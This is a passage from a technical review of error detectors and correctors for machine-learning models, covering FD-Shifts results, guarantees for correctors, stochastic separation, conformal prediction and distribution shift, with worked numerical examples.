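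A third baseline is the primary model retrained with all the data the corrector received. If the corrector learned from 5,000 newly labelled images or from rainfall data, the retrained model should get the same data. Otherwise the comparison measures the value of the new data rather than the value of a second model.

The last comparison is with a larger model at the same total cost. If the primary model costs one cent per answer and a rewriter adds another cent, the pair should be compared with a single model that costs two cents. If the rewriter runs on only a fifth of the answers, the average cost is 1.2 cents plus the cost of the detector, and the single model should cost the same. Another fair comparison is with letting the primary model try again on the same budget, and the tests of BackPlay used random masking for this purpose.

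### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues built FD-Shifts to compare error detectors that researchers had previously tested in separate fields. It covers six image datasets and tests detectors on distorted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and classes absent from training. They scored each detector on how well it detected the classifier's actual mistakes. Research on unusual inputs often tests only whether a detector recognizes that an image is unusual, although a classifier may classify such an image correctly.

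One of the detectors, ConfidNet, is a second network that estimates the probability the classifier gave to the true class. The table compares it with ordinary softmax confidence and with softmax probabilities averaged over 50 runs, each with random parts of the classifier switched off, a technique called dropout. The figures are AURCs multiplied by 1,000:

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Softmax with dropout | ConfidNet |
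|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 |
| Tissue, familiar hospitals | 10.1 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Tissue, unfamiliar hospital | 143 | 151 | 132 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10, distorted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-100, distorted | 289 | 269 | 290 |

ConfidNet did best on the tissue data, where results varied a lot between training runs, but it was far worse than softmax confidence on the wildlife data. None of the specialised detectors beat the softmax methods across the whole range of tests.

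The CIFAR results also changed an earlier conclusion. The ConfidNet paper had reported a higher AUROC for ConfidNet than for softmax with dropout, and Jaeger and colleagues reproduced this. But dropout made the classifier itself more accurate, and softmax with dropout had the better AURC on both datasets.

Detectors designed for unusual inputs did well only on very unfamiliar images. One of them measures how far an image's activations lie from those of the training images. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, this detector had a better AURC than softmax confidence on images from CIFAR-10's classes (219 compared with 238). Its AURC was worse on ordinary test images (21.4 compared with 14.2) and much worse on unfamiliar varieties of known classes (158 compared with 70).

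Traub and colleagues later rescored the benchmark with AUGRC. The top three of the 13 methods changed on five of the six datasets, but still no method consistently beat softmax confidence. Dropout improved softmax confidence in most settings and was still better than ConfidNet on ordinary CIFAR images.

Shin and Kim found a more reliable improvement with CANARY, which combines softmax confidence with a measure of unusual activations. They compared it with 19 other detectors, including TrustScore and SIRC, a detector that also combines softmax confidence with a second signal. The table shows the average excess AURC, multiplied by 1,000, on distorted, redrawn and unusually difficult images:

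| Classifier | Softmax confidence | TrustScore | SIRC | CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 58.2 | 69.3 | 60.1 | 57.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 61.4 | 62.7 | 59.3 | 56.9 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 87.5 | 89.6 | 83.1 | 78.0 |

Each row uses a single classifier, so excess AURC is a fair measure here. CANARY reduced it by 1%, 7% and 11%. Across five classifiers and 385 test conditions, TrustScore matched or beat softmax confidence in 130 conditions and this version of SIRC did so in 289, both far fewer than CANARY. These results revise the lesson of FD-Shifts. Replacing softmax confidence still usually fails, but adding the right signal to it can help a little.

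A poorly chosen signal can take a lot of computation without improving error detection. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested detectors that slightly rotate, blur or otherwise alter an image and check whether the classifier's answer changes. In 201 evaluations, the resulting score was worse on average than softmax confidence for every family of classifiers on unaltered test sets. For pretrained convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

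Their explanation starts from the classifier's scores before it turns them into probabilities. Let γ be the gap between the two highest scores, and Δ the list of changes in all the scores when someone alters the image. The answer can change only if

γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖.

An answer that changes easily therefore tends to have a small gap, which softmax confidence already reflects. Among images with similar gaps, the size of the change predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515, so it added little information beyond the gap. When noise distorted the images and made the classifier overconfident, checking for changed answers predicted errors better than the gap alone, but this gain didn't carry over to kinds of distortion absent from the detector's training.

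## What can be guaranteed for new inputs of the same kind?

A held-out test shows how well a corrector did on one set of cases, while a guarantee limits how badly it can do on new cases of the same kind, meaning independent draws from the same distribution as the known ones. If the distribution shifts, the guarantee no longer holds. Several guarantees require no assumptions about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the primary model, but each covers less than its name may suggest.

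### A guaranteed share of rejected errors

Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024), in *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, proved a theorem about correctors that accept or reject a classifier's answers. Their corrector handles each possible answer separately:

1. Collect labelled cases that played no part in building the classifier, and pick out those that received the answer in question. Some of these answers are right, and M of them are wrong.
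2. Reduce the signals for each case to a single score, using a projection fixed in advance, such as a Fisher discriminant. Low scores are suspect.
3. Choose a target Δ, such as 0.95, and find the lowest threshold at which at least that share of the M known errors falls at or below it.
4. Reject every new answer that scores at or below the threshold.

On average, the corrector then rejects at least a share ρ of new wrong answers, where

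ρ(Δ, M) = max over ε of (Δ − ε)(1 − 2e^(−2Mε²)),

and ε can take any value between 0 and Δ.

The last factor comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a statistical result from 1956. Plotting the share of the M known errors that fall at or below each score gives a staircase, which would approach the true curve if the number of errors grew without limit. The chance that the staircase differs from the true curve by more than ε at even one score is at most 2e^(−2Mε²), whatever the shape of the curve. Because the inequality covers all scores at once, it remains valid for a threshold that the developer chose by looking at the same errors.

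Suppose a developer has 50 known errors and a target of 0.95. The chance of a gap larger than ε = 0.2 is at most 2e^(−4), or 3.7%. In the other 96.3% of samples, the corrector rejects at least 0.95 − 0.2 = 75% of new errors. Even if it rejected none in the remaining 3.7%, the average across all samples would be 0.75 × 0.963 = 0.72. With 1,000 known errors, the lower bound on this average rises to 0.89.

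For right answers, the theorem limits how many the corrector rejects by mistake. If a share a of N known right answers falls at or below the threshold, it accepts at least a share 1 − ψ of new right answers, where

ψ(a, N) = min over ε of a + ε + 2e^(−2Nε²).

A corrector that rejects 20% of 500 known right answers should therefore accept at least 72% of new ones.

This second bound contains a measured share, a, which varies from sample to sample, so the bound can't hold for every sample. Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) revised both bounds in *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* so that they hold with a stated probability over the draw of the labelled cases. In the example with 50 errors, a developer can be 96% sure that the corrector will reject at least 75% of new errors.

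The bound on rejected errors is much lower than it needs to be. With 50 known errors and a target of 0.95, the threshold is the 48th-lowest score. A new error is equally likely to take any of the 51 possible places among the 50 known ones, and 48 of those places lie below the threshold. The average rejection rate is therefore at least 48/51, or 94%:

| Known errors | Bound from the theorem | Bound from ranking |
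|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Tyukin and colleagues note that nobody can tighten the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality without knowing more about the distribution. This limit applies to the whole distribution curve, but the rejection rate depends on only one point of it. For a single corrector built from 50 errors, an exact calculation gives a stronger guarantee than the inequality does, and the developer can be 95% sure that the corrector rejects at least 88% of new errors.

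### The pottery test

Tyukin and colleagues tested their corrector on photographs of broken Roman pottery. The neural network that sorted the fragments into five types of vessel did badly, assigning 78% of its training images to class 4 when only 40% belonged there. The corrector used 14 combinations of the network's 512 internal signals.

On 887 test images, the network got 42% right. The corrector withheld 730 of the network's answers, 464 of the 513 wrong ones but also 266 of the 374 right ones. Of the 157 answers that remained, 69% were right.

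The table shows how many wrong answers the corrector let through. The limits on known errors follow from the paper's targets, and the test counts follow from its reported shares:

| Class | Limit on known errors | Known errors let through | Bound for new errors | Test errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 of 288 | 28 (10%) | 19% | 9 of 75 (12%) |
| 2 | 11 of 53 | 19 (36%) | 43% | 5 of 16 (31%) |
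| 3 | 12 of 64 | 21 (33%) | 39% | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 4 | 59 of 1,562 | 61 (4%) | 9% | 17 of 395 (4%) |
| 5 | 10 of 45 | 18 (40%) | 46% | 11 of 15 (73%) |

In classes 3 and 5, the corrector let through a larger share of errors than the bound allows. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to the small number of test errors in those classes. If the true shares had been exactly at the bounds, chance would have produced results at least this bad 14% of the time in class 3 and 3% of the time in class 5. But by the ranking argument, the true shares should have averaged at most 20% and 24%, far below the bounds. Chance would then produce results this bad less than 1% of the time in each class.

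The other explanation is that the experiment broke one of the theorem's assumptions. Because labelled images were scarce, the researchers fitted the projections to the same images they used to set the thresholds. A projection fitted to 45 errors will usually separate those 45 better than it separates new ones. This matters less when there are many errors, and the shares hardly changed between the known errors and the test in classes 1 and 4, which had the most. Class 2 doesn't fit the pattern, since its share fell even though it had only 53 known errors, but it had just 16 test errors.

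Overfitting is therefore the better explanation for most of the excess, and small samples probably added to it. But neither explains why the corrector let through more known errors than the limit in the table's second column in all five classes. The algorithm's construction makes this impossible, so either the experiment used different thresholds or the paper misreports some of the numbers. In either case, the pottery test is poor evidence for or against the theorem.

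### A cleaner test

Brekin, Moldavskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Supervised Pairwise Graph Representations*, tested the theorem with calibration data that they kept apart from the primary model's training data. Their primary model was a small transformer that reverses sequences, and it got 72.4% of them right. They set the target at 0.8 and tried several signals, three of which appear here:

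| Signal | Wrong answers rejected: bound | Observed | Right answers accepted: bound | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from a second network | 0.722 | 0.821 | 0.650 | 0.704 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.722 | 0.826 | 0.512 | 0.559 |
| Hidden states, linear projection | 0.692 | 0.792 | 0.350 | 0.436 |

All 20 of their comparisons between a bound and an observed rate met the bound.

The corrector rejects nearly the same share of errors with all three signals, because it always sets its threshold to catch about 80% of the known errors. Random scores would also catch about 80% of errors, but they would reject about 80% of the right answers too. One signal is therefore better than another only if it lets the corrector keep more of the right answers.

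Users usually care instead about the chance that an accepted answer is right, which also depends on the primary model's accuracy. For the second network's score, at least 0.724 × 0.650 = 47% of all answers are right and accepted, and at most 0.276 × 0.278 = 8% are wrong and accepted. At least 86% of accepted answers should therefore be right, and the observed rates imply 91%. *Coping with AI errors with provable guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to upper and lower bounds on errors in the whole corrected system.

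Brekin and colleagues also applied the corrector to a model that reads brain scans and made only one error on 232 calibration examples. For this model, the theorem guarantees a rejection rate of only 0.025. Very accurate primary models are the hardest to give a useful guarantee for, because there are so few errors to learn from.

A guarantee also depends on what counts as an error. Ermilova and colleagues apply the theorem to the tokens of a small language model, and count a token as right if a larger model wrote the same token in the same position. Their bounds therefore cover agreement with the larger model, which may itself be wrong. Successive tokens also depend on one another, which violates the assumption that cases are independent. The paper proves that the measured curve still approaches the true one if this dependence fades quickly enough with distance. But the result contains constants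 that developers won't normally know, so they can't normally use it to calculate a numerical guarantee.

### Why a few known errors are easy to cut off

The stochastic separation theorems explain why such simple correctors can remove known errors without side effects. Each case is a point in a space whose coordinates are the system's signals, and a linear detector divides this space with a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in more than three dimensions.

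Suppose the points are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1. The part within 0.8 of the centre contains 0.8ⁿ of the volume in n dimensions, which is 64% in two dimensions but 0.0014% in 50. A random point in 50 dimensions therefore almost certainly lies within 0.2 of the surface.

We can cut the ball at a distance of 0.8 from the centre, at right angles to the line from the centre to one such point. The point lies in the cap beyond the cut. This cap fits into half of a smaller ball with a radius of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, so it contains at most ½ × 0.6⁵⁰ of the volume, or about 4 × 10⁻¹². With a billion other points in the ball, the chance that any of them lies in the cap is at most 0.4%, so Gorban and colleagues conclude that the cut separates the point from all the others with a probability of about 99.6%. If the point is a known error and the others are correct outputs, a linear detector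 can flag the error without flagging any correct output.

*Stochastic Separation Theorems* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2017) showed that, for 2.7 million random points in a 100-dimensional ball, there is a 99% chance that each point has a hyperplane separating it from all the others. The paper also proved a similar result for points whose coordinates are independent and bounded.

Real signals are neither evenly spread nor independent. In *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020) describe broader conditions, which require that extreme values are rare and that no small region contains a large share of the cases. One of their theorems applies to an error drawn from a distribution that meets these conditions. The correct outputs can arise in any way, as long as they lie in the ball. For one choice of settings, the theorem guarantees a 99% chance of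 separating the error from about 828,000 other points in 100 dimensions. The number falls to 91 in 50 dimensions, and in 10 dimensions there is no such guarantee for even one point.

The number of dimensions here is the number of independent directions in which the data vary, which may be far smaller than the number of signals. If 1,000 signals all rise and fall together, the points lie on a line and the data have one dimension. In the pottery test, 14 combinations of the 512 signals captured 99.87% of the variation among correctly classified images. With 14 dimensions and the same settings, the theorem again provides no guarantee.

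Separating a known error also doesn't ensure that the detector will catch new ones. In the 50-dimensional example, the cap contains 4 × 10⁻¹² of the ball's volume. If new errors were spread evenly through the ball, as the correct outputs are, the detector would catch about one in 250 billion. The cap is so small that the detector would miss almost all new errors, just as it spares almost all correct outputs.

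A clean separation also does not show that the error is distinctive. Since a hyperplane can separate any point from the rest, a developer could label a randomly chosen correct output an error and separate it just as cleanly. This geometry may explain part of Gorban and colleagues' success in removing false pedestrian alarms.

A detector built from known errors can catch new ones if errors form clusters, for example because one type of lamp post keeps triggering false alarms. The separation theorems don't establish that such clusters exist in a given system. Held-out errors can show whether they do, and the 2024 theorem can then turn the result into a guarantee. The separation theorems are most useful when a known mistake keeps recurring in nearly the same form and the aim is to fix it without disturbing anything else.

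### Intervals that are right on average

For numerical predictions, conformal prediction turns a second model's estimate of the error into an interval with guaranteed coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes it as a way to convert any rough measure of uncertainty into a rigorous one. Split conformal prediction, the common version, requires calibration cases that were not used to train the models.

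Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Forecast After the Forecast*, use this method on forecasting models that they leave unchanged. A small second model learns w(x), the typical size of the error for inputs x. On each of n calibration cases, they divide the actual size of the error by the predicted size:

s = |y − ŷ| / w(x).

To cover a share 1 − α of new cases, the standard method sorts these ratios and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If q is this ratio, the interval for a new case is

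ŷ ± q w(x).

Suppose a second model predicts that delivery forecasts miss by 2 minutes on dry days and 5 on wet days. The platform then checks nine further deliveries:

| | Predicted size | Actual sizes | Ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 |
| Wet | 5 | 2, 4, 6, 9, 12 | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 |

For 80% coverage, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth-smallest ratio is 2.0. A 30-minute forecast therefore gets an interval of 26 to 34 minutes on a dry day and 20 to 40 minutes on a wet day. Without the second model, the platform would use the eighth-smallest error, 9 minutes, and give every 30-minute forecast an interval of 21 to 39 minutes.

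The guarantee follows from the same ranking argument as before. The ratio for a new delivery is equally likely to take any of ten places among the nine known ratios, and in eight of those places it is no larger than 2.0. Even if the second model's estimates of the error's size are useless, the intervals still have at least 80% coverage on average, though some will be wider than necessary. Developers could also use this step to fix intervals such as RIO's, some of which were too wide.

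The method needs at least 19 calibration cases to give a finite interval with 95% coverage. With nine cases, the position would be (9 + 1) × 0.95, rounded up to 10, and there is no tenth ratio, so the only valid interval is infinitely wide. The formula in the paper by Liang and colleagues leaves out the "+ 1", so with 100 calibration cases and a goal of 90%, it guarantees only 90/101, or about 89%.

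Labelled cases also have to be split between training the model of the error's size and calibrating it. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) suggests using more than half of the data for training when the model is complex.

### What average coverage leaves open

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, calls this property marginal coverage. It is an average over all new cases, so good coverage in one group can hide bad coverage in another. If a quarter of deliveries come on wet days, the platform's intervals could cover 60% of those and 87% of the rest and still reach 80% overall. Scaling the intervals with a second model that has learned how errors grow in the rain narrows such gaps but doesn't rule them out. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026), which applies the method to networks that imitate physics calculations,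 notes that intervals scaled this way keep their overall coverage but aren't guaranteed to be calibrated locally.

The platform can calibrate wet and dry days separately, which guarantees 80% coverage for each group. But each further division leaves fewer calibration cases per group, and the platform can't keep dividing until each group is a single input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee coverage at every input unless its intervals are infinitely long on average.

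Marginal coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets, while a developer has only one. An unlucky set leads to intervals that are too narrow for as long as the system uses them. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) gives a limit for this. With n calibration cases, the chance that the share of missed values exceeds α by more than

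√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

is at most δ. With 100 cases and a goal of 90%, the developer can be 95% sure of covering at least 78% of new cases. With 1,000 cases, the figure is 86%.

### Patches that must pass a check

A guarantee can also come from testing each correction before it takes effect. *Multiaccuracy* (2018) describes a method of this kind for classifiers that developers can't open up. The goal is that predictions should be unbiased in every subgroup that an auditing procedure can identify, as well as overall. For a predicted probability f(x) and an outcome y of 0 or 1, this means that

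|E[g(x)(y − f(x))]| ≤ α

for every group in a chosen collection, where g(x) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The auditor searches a small labelled validation set for a group that breaks this rule. If it finds one, the method corrects the predictions for that group and searches again.

A simple version for squared error shows why the search has to end. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 20% risk of a disease, but 30% of them have it. If the group makes up a tenth of all patients, raising its predictions by ten percentage points lowers the overall squared error by 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001. If the error starts at 0.16 and every patch must lower it by at least 0.001, there can be at most 160 patches.

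Once the search ends, the predictions are right on average in each group the auditor can find, but they may still be badly wrong for some members of a group. For example, if the auditor can identify rural patients but not smokers, the model can overestimate risk for rural non-smokers and underestimate it for rural smokers by amounts that cancel out.

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) opens the search to outsiders, much as software companies pay people who find security flaws. A participant submits a patch, which consists of a group of inputs on which the current model does badly and a model that does better there. If held-out data confirm the improvement, the system uses the new model for that group. When a patch for a tenth of all scans lowers the error rate in that group from 30% to 20%, the overall error rate falls by one percentage point.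 If the organisers accept only patches that lower the overall rate by at least half a percentage point, and the initial model has an error rate of 15%, they can accept at most 30 patches.

Groups can overlap, so a patch for patients over 70 could undo an earlier improvement for rural patients. The algorithm can then return rural patients to the version of the model that worked better for them. In principle, the groups don't conflict, because the most accurate prediction for an 80-year-old rural patient is the same whichever group the patient is counted in. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that the process ends either when the model is as accurate as possible or when the participants can't find any more improvements. In the second case, large errors may remain in groups that nobody checked.

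The guarantee is only as reliable as the held-out check. If 100 people each submit one patch without seeing the held-out data, about 38,000 cases are enough to be 95% sure that no measured gain in overall accuracy exceeds the true gain by more than two percentage points. This figure covers the worst case, and fewer cases are often enough. If participants learn which patches passed, they can adjust their next ones to the held-out data, so the organisers need more cases or new ones.

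### What each guarantee covers

All of these guarantees apply to groups of cases, so the output for any single input can still be wrong, even when the corrector has accepted it.

| Method | Promise | Main assumption | Not promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrector theorem | Rejects at least a known share of wrong answers and accepts at least a known share of right ones | Independent cases from one distribution; classifier, signals and projection chosen without the calibration data | That an accepted answer is right, or that the corrector keeps many right answers |
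| Stochastic separation | A linear cut very probably isolates a known error from correct outputs | Data that truly vary in many dimensions, with few extreme values and no dense small regions | That the cut catches any new error |
| Conformal prediction | Intervals contain at least a chosen share of true values on average | New and calibration cases are interchangeable; calibration cases played no part in training | That the interval for one input contains the true value, that every group gets the same coverage, or that intervals are narrow |
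| Multiaccuracy | Almost no average bias in any group that the auditor can identify | Validation data that represent later use; an auditor able to find the biased groups | Accuracy within a group, or in groups outside the auditor's reach |
| Bias bounties | Accepted patches lower the error, until participants find no more | Held-out data that represent later use and that participants haven't adapted to | That no large errors remain, or that the prediction for one person is right |

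## What happens when the inputs or the primary model change?

A primary model tends to fail on inputs unlike its training data. A corrector would be most useful on those inputs, but it usually learned from the same kinds of inputs as the primary model, so it has no better evidence. If a delivery platform has served only one city, neither its forecasting model's training data nor its log of past errors includes deliveries to a mountain village. Orders to the village may take an hour longer than forecast, but a corrector trained in the city will still add its usual ten minutes for rain. The corrector has an advantage only if its log covers cases missing from the primary model's training data, such as a winter that came after the primary model was trained.

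### Changes in the inputs and changes in the answers

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* defines covariate shift as a change in the mix of inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and answers the same. If the share of deliveries made on wet days rises from a quarter to a half but rain still adds ten minutes, a corrector that adds ten minutes on wet days remains right. Under label shift, some answers become more common but each answer still comes with the same kinds of input, as when a disease spreads but its symptoms don't change.

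The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change, as when couriers switch from bicycles to vans and rain hardly slows them any more. The corrector is then wrong even on inputs that are common in its training log.

The kind of change a corrector faces depends on its inputs. A corrector without rainfall data can only add the average delay, so when the share of wet deliveries rises from a quarter to half, the right correction rises from 2.5 to 5 minutes. If the corrector has rainfall data, the right correction for a given input stays the same.

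A model can fail completely when the relation between its inputs and its target changes. In *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) predicted how gene activity in human cells responds to a CRISPR experiment. With measurements from day 2, a linear model had an R² of 0.356, meaning that it explained about 36% of the variation. When the inputs were measurements from day 7, its R² fell to −0.145, worse than always predicting the average. More flexible models failed too. By contrast, a model trained on a different type of cell kept most of its ability to rank the responses. The failure over time is partly due to the study's design, because the target was the change from day 2 to day 7. A high reading on day 2 tends to go with a small change and a high reading on day 7 with a large one, so the relation can reverse.

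### Extending a correction beyond its data

A linear corrector is risky outside its training range because its corrections keep growing with the input. Suppose a corrector is trained on bicycle deliveries of 1 to 5 kilometres. The primary model's delivery-time forecasts are right at 1 kilometre and 4 minutes too low at 5, so the corrector learns to add one minute for each kilometre after the first. A 20-kilometre order then goes by van, and the primary forecast is only 2 minutes too low. The corrector adds 19 minutes, which makes the forecast 17 minutes too high.

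A limit on corrections would have prevented most of this. The table compares three limits, and shows what each would cost if the pattern did continue and the primary forecast was really 19 minutes too low:

| Limit | Correction | Error left if the forecast was 2 minutes too low | Error left if it was 19 minutes too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +19 | 17 | 0 |
| Apply half of every correction | +9.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
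| Add at most 4 minutes, the largest correction in the log | +4 | 2 | 15 |
| Add nothing beyond 5 kilometres | 0 | 2 | 19 |

A cap works under any shift. If no correction exceeds c minutes, correcting a forecast can never increase its error by more than c minutes. A cap of 4 minutes also leaves every correction within the log's range unchanged, while halving weakens all of them. (RIO's Gaussian process needs no separate cap, because its corrections shrink toward zero on unfamiliar cases.)

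Switching a corrector off requires a way to recognise unfamiliar inputs, and checking the range of each input separately may not be enough. Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, tested this in a climate model that a neural network corrects as it runs. The network works on columns of air, each described by values at 79 levels. One check, the box, accepts a column if every value lies between the lowest and highest in the training data. The other is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training columns. The researchers simulated a year and compared the results with a more detailed simulation:

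| Correction | Columns left uncorrected | Temperature error (K) | Rainfall error (mm per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.09 | 1.78 |
| Temperature and humidity | 0% | 1.86 | 1.43 |
| Temperature, humidity and wind | 0% | 2.43 (crashed after 38 days) | 3.39 |
| The same, with the box | 36% | 5.15 | 3.57 |
| The same, with the learned boundary | 51% | 1.53 | 1.24 |

The box prevented the crash, but the temperature error was more than twice that of the uncorrected model. A column can fall inside the box because each of its 79 temperatures is ordinary on its own, even if the combination never occurs in the training data. The learned boundary gave the lowest errors, although it turned the correction off in half of all columns. But for the corrector without wind, which was already stable, a similar boundary raised the temperature error from 1.86 to 1.97 K.

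Later correctors, such as the one for the E3SM climate model, have been more stable.

### Error detectors on new tasks and languages

An error detector can do better than chance on a new task without doing better than a simpler method. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to detect errors from the hidden states of four language models. They used ten datasets, ranging from trivia and mathematics to film reviews, and tested each probe on the datasets it hadn't trained on. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, the chance level, but the probes rarely beat a baseline that needs no training: the lowest score the model gave to any token in the answer. When they did, the training and test tasks usually needed similar skills, as with two sets of factual questions.

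This test favored the probes. The researchers counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 because a reversed signal is still informative, but a developer without labels for the new task wouldn't know to reverse it. They also used each test dataset to choose which layer and token the probes read.

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, changed only the language. They put 772 questions from TruthfulQA to six models in English and in Arabic, and trained a small network to spot false answers from each model's internal signals. The table shows the AUROCs, multiplied by 100:

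| Primary model | Arabic answers, detector trained in Arabic | Arabic answers, detector trained in English | English answers, detector trained in English | English answers, detector trained in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allam | 64.7 | 50.7 | 69.9 | 57.3 |
| Silma | 78.9 | 43.3 | 70.0 | 43.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 77.6 | 78.0 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| Ministral | 79.4 | 63.4 | 71.5 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 70.6 | 66.7 | 69.8 | 59.7 |
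| Aya | 76.0 | 73.4 | 82.9 | 57.3 |

Silma's detectors did worse than guessing when used in a different language from the one they were trained on. Phi-4-mini's did about as well as before, although the paper states that every model's results got worse. Aya's detector lost 3 points when moved from English to Arabic and 26 points when moved from Arabic to English. A developer would need labelled answers in the new language to find out how well a detector works there.

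On HalluScore, a different set of Arabic questions, detectors trained on other questions sometimes seemed to do better than those trained on HalluScore itself. For Aya, a detector trained on the translated TruthfulQA questions scored 86.5, compared with 79.8 for one trained on HalluScore. But judging from the reported scores, Aya got only about 12 of the 206 test questions right, so both figures depend on very few correct answers.

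CANARY did at least as well as softmax confidence in 382 of 385 tests on shifted images, even though Shin and Kim chose its settings using only ordinary images. In the other three tests, its AUROC was at most 0.0002 lower. Across all 385 tests, TrustScore fell as much as 0.13 below softmax confidence, and another detector based on activations fell as much as 0.44 below it. CANARY is safer because softmax confidence makes up 70% to 95% of the weight in its score, which limits the effect of a misleading second signal.

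Softmax confidence gets worse under shift. For ViT-B/16, its average AUROC was about 0.025 lower on the shifted images than on ordinary ones, and CANARY recovered less than 0.001 of that loss.

### The same shift can be harmless or disastrous

Detecting that the inputs have changed doesn't reveal how much harm will follow. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, compared eight classification tasks on supply-chain records. The models learned from records before February 2020. Lee calibrated them on records from February to July 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic began, and tested them on later ones. Each system used conformal prediction to produce a set of labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time. Five of the tasks show the range of results:

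| Label to predict | Coverage, February to July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 | Share of importance in the top input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 54% |
| Shipping condition | 93.5% | 21.8% | 51% |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | 47% |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 43% |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | 24% |

Coverage fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points across the eight tasks. Three standard tests for a change in the inputs detected a shift in every task, including the one where coverage fell by only 0.1 points. The size of the measured shift had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage. Eight tasks are too few to rule out a moderate relation, but an operator can't use tests that flag every task to decide which model to stop. With about 90,000 to 400,000 test records per task, such tests can also detect differences too small to matter.

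Heavy reliance on a single input was a better warning sign and had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss. The models for shipping condition and sales group relied most on a sale's document number, and almost none of these numbers occurred in both periods. The sales-office model also relied heavily on one input, the sales organisation, but this changed much less. Lee found this pattern in gradient-boosted trees, and it was much weaker in random forests and neural networks.

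Repairs only partly worked. Quarterly retraining raised coverage by 19 points for shipping condition but by only 2 for sales group. Another method, which adjusts the label sets as the correct answers arrive, restored much of the lost coverage, but the sets for sales group grew to contain 74% to 89% of the 459 possible labels.

### Reweighting past cases

If only the mix of inputs has changed, and the developers know how, they can restore the coverage guarantee. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give more weight to calibration cases whose inputs have become more common. Let w(x) be the likelihood of input x in use divided by its likelihood in the calibration data. For a new input x, calibration case i receives the share

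w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)].

The new case receives the remaining share, and its error is treated as infinite. The interval extends to the smallest error for which the shares of all errors up to that size add up to at least the desired coverage.

Suppose nine past forecasts missed by 1, 2, 3 and 4 minutes on dry days and by 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12 minutes on wet days. Wet days then rise from 50% of deliveries to 80%, so each wet case gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each dry case 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. For a new wet delivery, the weights, including its own, add up to 4 × 0.4 + 6 × 1.6 = 11.2, and an 80% interval has to cover 80% of that, or 8.96. Errors of up to 9 minutes account for only 8.0, so the interval has to extend 12 minutes either way, compared with 9 without weights.

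Developers can estimate w without any new answers by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, w is proportional to p/(1 − p). The method still assumes that the relation between inputs and answers hasn't changed, and that every kind of new input could have occurred in the calibration data. For a village that the platform didn't serve before, w is infinite, which makes the interval infinite too.

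Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, artificially shifting two of the five inputs. Ordinary intervals with a target of 90% covered only 82.2% of the values. Weighted intervals covered 90.8% with the true ratio and 91.0% with an estimated one. The ratio is much harder to estimate when there are many inputs.

Weighting also reduces the effective number of cases, commonly calculated as (Σw)² / Σw², which is 6.9 for the nine deliveries. Some guarantees weaken far more. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one small group is 21 times as common in use as in calibration, while everything else hardly changes. By the formula, the calibration set loses only about a sixth of its effective size, but bounds that depend on the largest such ratio treat it as 21 times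 smaller.

### Detecting failure without labels

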